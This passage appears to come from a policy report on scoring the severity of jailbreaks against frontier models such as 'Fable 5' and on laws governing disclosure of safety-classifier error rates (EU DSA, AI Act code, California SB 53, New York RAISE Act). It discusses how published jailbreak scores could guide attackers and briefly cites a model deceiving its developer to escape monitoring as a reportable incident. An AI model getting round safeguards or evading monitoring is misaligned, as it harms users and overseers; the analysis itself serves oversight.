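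Government graders would have their own biases. After imposing export controls, officials might not want to conclude that the jailbreak had been trivial. The public might also be unable to check their ratings. The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* describes a related programme in which the scoring is classified and the government has not decided how to disclose the results.

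Developers and officials could test any of these scales by having several teams score the same 20 jailbreaks separately. If Anthropic's staff consistently rated the jailbreaks lower than CAISI and outside researchers did, readers would know how much to discount its ratings. If the teams often disagreed by two levels in both directions, the rules would need to be clearer before anyone based an export control on them.

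### When every model has the same gap

Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that today's advanced capability may become commonplace defensive practice. A severity scale with a fixed baseline would keep rating techniques as emergencies after they had become common.

But the Log4Shell example oversimplifies a moving baseline. Defenders have had years to fix Log4Shell, so an attacker who finds it today gains little. When several new models can find a flaw that nobody has fixed, jailbreaking any one of them also adds almost no capability, but the flaw is still dangerous.

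Suppose five companies release equally capable models, and attackers can jailbreak all of them. Each jailbreak gives attackers nothing they can't get from the other four models, so all five score CJS-0, although together they give attackers a great deal. If four companies then repair their models, the fifth model's jailbreak becomes serious even though that model hasn't changed.

Weak safeguards at one company can therefore lower the severity ratings of jailbreaks at another. If Grok 4.5 had the same hacking ability as Fable 5, Grok's low jailbreak cost in FAR.AI's test would be a reason to score Fable 5 jailbreaks lower. The lower score would correctly measure the extra risk from Fable 5, but it would also give Anthropic less reason to repair the gap. The Forum seems aware of this problem. According to Tom's Hardware, it stresses that a score of zero doesn't mean developers should ignore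 a jailbreak.

Developers could report two ratings for each jailbreak: how much it helps a user compared with all other available tools, and how much it helps compared with having no AI model. In the example with five companies, the first rating would be zero for every jailbreak and the second would be high. A government that saw both would know that restricting one company's model would achieve little and that all five needed repairs.

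The moving baseline also makes trends hard to interpret. If a developer's average level fell from CJS-3 to CJS-1 in a year, its classifier might have improved, or its competitors might have released more capable models. Readers could tell these explanations apart if the developer published the list of comparison tools with each rating and sometimes re-scored old jailbreaks against the new list.

### Whether a published score helps attackers

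A severity level alone gives an attacker very little information. Someone who reads that Fable 5 has an unfixed CJS-3 jailbreak learns that a search might succeed, but not what to try. The scores on the four axes reveal more. If capability gain is high and discoverability is low, a well-funded group may decide a long search is worthwhile. If discoverability is at its maximum, even an unskilled attacker knows the method is probably online.

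These hints lose most of their value once the developer has fixed the gap, so it makes sense to publish the detailed scores only then. Customers may need the overall level earlier, for instance to decide whether to disconnect a model from important systems. If a jailbreak has no quick fix, the developer has to weigh the benefit of telling customers the level against the risk of encouraging people to look for the jailbreak.

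Disclosure was unusually safe in the Fable 5 case because news reports had already revealed that a bypass existed, and nobody could exploit it in Fable 5 while the model was offline. Anthropic or the government could have published provisional scores in June, along with the comparison models and success rates, without describing the technique. The public would have known whether the two sides disagreed about the capability gain or about something else, such as how quickly Anthropic had responded.

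Publishing only selected ratings could mislead readers. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it said it had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. If "critical" meant CJS-4, that statement would be true whether the model had no known jailbreaks or a dozen rated CJS-3. A count of confirmed jailbreaks at each level would distinguish these cases without revealing how the jailbreaks worked.

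## What the law requires providers to publish and lets them withhold

Neither EU nor Californian law requires a full count of jailbreak ratings, so Anthropic could choose which ones to mention when it released Fable 5.1. The EU does make companies publish error rates for one kind of classifier, which online platforms use to remove users' posts. For the classifiers that guard frontier models, the main laws require developers to describe risks and safeguards but let them decide which figures to give.

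### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers services that carry or store other people's content, from web hosts to social networks. Article 15 requires them to publish a moderation report at least once a year, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of any automated tools. Very large platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report every six months and give the accuracy figures separately for each official EU language. Micro and small companies are exempt unless they run a very large platform, according to the text reprinted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*.

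The DSA defines content moderation as action against material from users, so Article 15 probably doesn't cover a classifier that blocks a model's own answer. Anthropic publishes some tables under the DSA, but the stricter duties apply only to very large services. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists these services and their reports up to August 2026, and the list includes no AI chatbot.

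At first, platforms could decide what "accuracy" meant. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) warned that this allowed deficient reporting, because the DSA did not specify the test data or who decides which answers are correct. They also noted that literal accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor measure when violations are rare.

Since July 2025, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has required companies to use a common spreadsheet with fields for accuracy, precision and recall, and separate rows for each moderation system. They must also describe how they calculated the figures. The European Commission considers a report incomplete if the company leaves out part of the form without a specific and objective reason.

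On the form, platforms report all three measures "for automatically removed content". That scope makes sense for precision, which a platform can estimate by having people re-check a sample of removed posts. Recall also requires an estimate of the violating posts that stayed up, and the instructions don't include a method for finding them.

### What Facebook, TikTok and YouTube reported

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports in the new format from eight social networks. These are some of the overall figures for July to December 2025:

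| Service | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Facebook's figures can all be correct, even though they look contradictory. If 500 of 100,000 posts break the rules, a classifier with 52% recall and 96% precision catches 260 of them, misses 240 and wrongly flags about 11 harmless posts. Its accuracy still rounds to 100%, because it makes only about 251 mistakes in 100,000 decisions.

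YouTube's figures for users' content are an even better reason not to rely on accuracy. If all three describe the same material, about 1.1% of it broke the rules, so a classifier that never flagged anything would also have been right 98.9% of the time. YouTube's automated moderation probably doesn't miss 998 violations out of 1,000, so the company may have measured something other than recall in the usual sense.

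TikTok's recall figure may measure something different again. Its report gives recall of 93.8% and precision of 97.6%. Social Media Today reports the same numbers from a TikTok statement, which says that automated systems acted on 93.8% of all violating content without human review and that 97.6% of automated decisions were confirmed as correct. If "all violating content" means only the content that TikTok found, the 93.8% is the share of that content that automated systems acted on without human review.

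The share of removals made by machines could be much higher than their recall. For example, a platform might have 1,000 videos that break its rules. If machines remove 600, human reviewers remove 40, and nobody finds the other 360, then machines made 93.8% of the removals, but their recall was 60%.

Comparing one company's figures over time is also risky. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025, before the common form applied. For the second half, it reported 91.8%. A change in what TikTok counted is a more likely explanation for the drop than much worse moderation.

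The breakdown by language was supposed to show whether a classifier works worse in Maltese, for example, than in English. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. The paper is inconsistent about LinkedIn. Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of posts. Country figures are a poor substitute, since a classifier that fails in Russian could still look accurate in Latvia's average.

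Trujillo and colleagues also compared the reports with a public EU database in which platforms must record each moderation decision. The two should agree, but YouTube reported 30 million decisions made on its own initiative about users' content, while the database contained about 170,000. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. The researchers suspect that separate teams or systems produce the two records.

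In March 2026, the European Commission said that the new format made it possible to "easily compare" the volume of moderation decisions across platforms. These discrepancies make the volumes harder to compare than the Commission suggested, and the accuracy figures are much less comparable than the volumes.

### Audits and corrected reports

The DSA requires very large platforms to have an independent audit at least once a year and to publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. Zornetta (2026) considers this one of the DSA's most significant innovations, because critics have long seen transparency reports as public relations that nobody could verify.

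The companies choose and pay their auditors, which is also normal in financial auditing but gives the auditors a reason not to upset their clients. Google, for example, appointed Ernst & Young again for its second round of audits, which the firm completed in August 2025. Some companies have also been slow to publish. KPMG (2026) found that Temu and the pornography site XNXX, both designated as very large platforms in 2024, had not published an audit report as of December 2025.

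The EU's rule on corrections is worth copying for AI developers' system cards. A company that changes a published report must mark the new version, highlight and explain the changes, and keep all versions public for five years. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026), released on 1 April, therefore appears alongside the original from 27 February. Under such a rule, Anthropic's original estimate of how much traffic Fable 5's hidden safeguard affected would have stayed public.

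In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Max Davy of the Oxford Internet Institute argues that the DSA mostly requires the wrong figures. He gives an example from late 2024, when Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in a quarter, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled. Meta had probably removed more harmless posts, but nobody outside the company could say how many more without knowing its precision, the share of removed posts that actually broke the rules.

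Davy goes too far in dismissing the legal requirements, since the Commission's form requires platforms to report precision and recall. But it requires them only for automated moderation, so a platform can leave out mistakes by its human reviewers. Davy is more convincing when he argues that companies largely chose the other figures they must now report. When the Commission prepared the DSA, it asked companies which figures they already published voluntarily, and the final list was very similar.

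### The EU's code for general-purpose AI

Frontier models come under a different EU law, the AI Act, which has extra rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, published in July 2025, or by other means.

Developers that sign the code's safety and security chapter send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a framework explaining how they manage serious risks and a report on each model. The report is due before the model goes on sale in the EU and must describe the safeguards and their limitations. The code mentions filters on a model's inputs and outputs as one possible safeguard, so a known gap in a classifier could belong in this report.

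The public receives less information. Developers publish summaries only if necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and they may remove details that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A high-level description of the safeguards is enough.

This arrangement is a sensible way to avoid publishing a working attack, because the AI Office can see details that attackers shouldn't. But the code doesn't require any common measure, such as recall at a stated false-positive rate. One developer could send the AI Office detailed error rates by field while another sends test results that can't be compared with them, and their public summaries might look much the same.

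### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators.

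SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law can therefore apply when a classifier misses requests about biological weapons, but not when it wrongly blocks thousands of nurses. It doesn't prescribe an error rate for either kind of mistake.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The definition mostly requires actual harm, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this substantially increases the risk of catastrophe. A jailbreak that researchers find before anyone gets hurt apparently doesn't count, so the bypass that led to the export controls on Fable 5 probably would not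 have had to be reported in California.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's violations of its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes that it is unclear what would count as violating a framework. The paper scores 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

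Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, set a demanding standard for a young industry, and their scores measure written promises rather than behaviour. But SB 53 enforces written promises. A cautious lawyer would therefore recommend promising "appropriate safeguards" rather than 95% recall on a defined test, because a classifier that misses a fifth of harmful requests might not violate the first promise, while 94% recall would clearly violate the second.

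New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The act creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers.

SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit, but other state legislation, including Illinois' SB 315, addresses audits. As introduced in 2025, California's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and allowed the public to report auditors' misconduct. An early version of California's SB 813 would have had the attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers, and would have given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over injuries.

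If a framework commits a provider only to regular tests of its safety classifiers, an auditor can confirm that the tests took place without checking how many harmful requests got through. To verify a recall figure, the auditor would need the test data, the threshold and proof that the tested classifier was the one in use. A register of auditors or a certificate doesn't by itself give anyone access to these.

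### Liability for an exaggerated figure

A company can also face legal action over an accuracy figure that no law required it to publish. Workado, an American firm, sold a classifier meant to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text.

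If half of the test texts came from an AI, random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. According to the FTC, the underlying model had been trained mainly to classify academic writing, but Workado had presented the tool as suitable for a much wider range of text.

The FTC finalized its order against Workado in August 2025. The company must have reliable evidence for any claim about the accuracy of its detectors, keep that evidence, notify customers and file compliance reports. It did not have to pay a fine, so the case may not deter other companies much.

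The developer of a safety classifier could face a similar complaint if it advertised "99% of attacks blocked" based on a single known technique and customers took the figure to cover attacks in general. SB 53 adds a narrower rule that prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. The rule exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith.

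But these rules penalize companies only for what they say. Workado would not have violated them if it had called its detector "advanced" and published no accuracy figure. A developer that is unsure whether its recall is 80% or 95% can avoid the risk of making a false claim by publishing no figure, unless another law requires one.

### What companies may remove

Laws and company policies allow developers to withhold information for similar reasons. They differ more in what the developer has to do afterwards.

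| Rule or policy | Grounds for withholding | Explanation required | Who gets the full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, risk and audit reports | Confidential information, security of the service, public security, harm to users | Yes, to regulators | The Commission and a national regulator |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | Effectiveness of safeguards, sensitive commercial information | None to the public | The AI Office |
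| California's SB 53 | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Yes, in the published document, as far as safely possible | Nobody automatically, but the developer must keep it for five years |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Where necessary, for example to protect intellectual property or safety | None | No recipient promised |

OpenAI's clause is the loosest because its two grounds for withholding information are only examples. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was about as loose. It committed Anthropic to publishing key information about evaluations but not "sensitive details". A company that relied on such a clause could leave information out of a report without telling readers. Under SB 53, it would have to describe what kind of information it had removed and why.

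OpenAI withheld its biology scenarios from the GPT-5.6 card, but it gave the reason and said that outside experts had seen them. This is more than its own policy requires and close to what SB 53 requires.

The laws' grounds for redaction easily cover a working jailbreak or the details of how a developer detects suspicious accounts. Withholding a classifier's overall miss rate for biology is harder to justify. A developer might call the rate a trade secret, but it would have to explain how a competitor could use it. Public safety is also a weak ground, because an attacker couldn't learn what to try from the rate.

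In practice, a developer doesn't need these arguments, because redaction rules apply to information that a required document would otherwise contain. SB 53 doesn't require miss rates or false-positive rates, so a developer can leave them out of its transparency report without having to explain a redaction. The DSA's form, however, has a field for recall, and a platform that leaves it empty needs a reason. The exemption for confidential information in the DSA's risk and audit reports doesn't extend to the form's accuracy fields.

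If AI developers' reports had a similar field, a developer could still write "withheld for public safety" in place of its classifier's recall on nerve agents. But readers would know whether the developer had measured it.

### Three ways disclosure laws fail

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three gaps that can make a disclosure law ineffective. The paper is about AI training data, and some of the problems it covers, such as copyright, have little to do with safety classifiers. But the three gaps are still useful for assessing the laws on safeguards.

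The first is a specification gap, in which the required disclosure can't achieve its stated purpose. For instance, California law requires developers to say whether their training data includes personal information. People can't learn from a general "yes" whether a model was trained on their own data, and would need a way to search the dataset to find out.

The same exercise for safety classifiers gives this result:

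| Question | Least that would answer it | Closest requirement for frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Will the classifier block my work? | False-positive rate for my field | None in SB 53 or the EU code |
| How much harmful material gets through? | Recall by field, with the test and false-positive rate | A summary of risk assessments under SB 53; a fuller account for the AI Office |
| Which of two models has better safeguards? | Results from the same test on both | None in SB 53 or the EU code |

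The DSA comes closer because it names the right measures. But the figures from YouTube and TikTok suggest that a law also has to define those measures precisely enough that companies count the same things.

The second is an enforcement gap between what companies must disclose and what anyone checks. Shen and colleagues take their main example from American food labels. In 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products in random samples had incorrect vitamin A and C content on their labels. Regulators later stopped doing random checks, and from 1998 to 2008 the agency obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

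The vitamin content of food is much easier to check than a classifier's miss rate. A laboratory can buy a packet of cereal and test it without the manufacturer's permission. Outsiders can check for false alarms in a similar way, as they did with Fable 5, but they need the developer's cooperation to measure misses properly. A law on classifier errors would therefore depend even more than food law does on inspectors with access.

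Shen and colleagues recommend that a disclosure law name one main enforcement agency, give it enough resources and set penalties in proportion to the violation. They find that California's law on training data, AB 2013, falls short on all three. It names no agency, and the maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, compared with €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover under the EU's AI Act.

SB 53 does better because it clearly makes the attorney general responsible for enforcement. Its maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company subject to all its duties, and 0.005% for a company with $20 billion in revenue. A single fine would hardly affect the larger company, but a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules might.

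Honest disclosure can also cost a developer more than breaking the disclosure law. Shen and colleagues argue that a developer might rationally prefer a small fine under AB 2013 to publishing facts that copyright owners could use in court. A developer whose classifier has a high miss rate could make the same choice if it feared lawsuits from the victims of an attack. Higher penalties would change this incentive, as would some legal protection for developers that report gaps and repair them promptly.

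The third gap is that disclosure may not change behaviour. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research that found most people consider mandatory disclosures neither understandable nor useful. Few Facebook users will look up the platform's recall in Slovak in a spreadsheet. It is also too early to know whether the EU's form has improved moderation, because platforms published their first reports in this format in February 2026 and their second in August.

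Disclosure has clearly changed a safeguard in one case. Anthropic made Fable 5's hidden safeguard visible after researchers read about it in the system card and objected. They saw at once that it could spoil their own work, and they had a public platform to complain from. The people put at risk by low recall for biology will probably never read the figure, so publishing it is likely to change a developer's behaviour only if a regulator, a large customer or a journalist takes up the issue for them.
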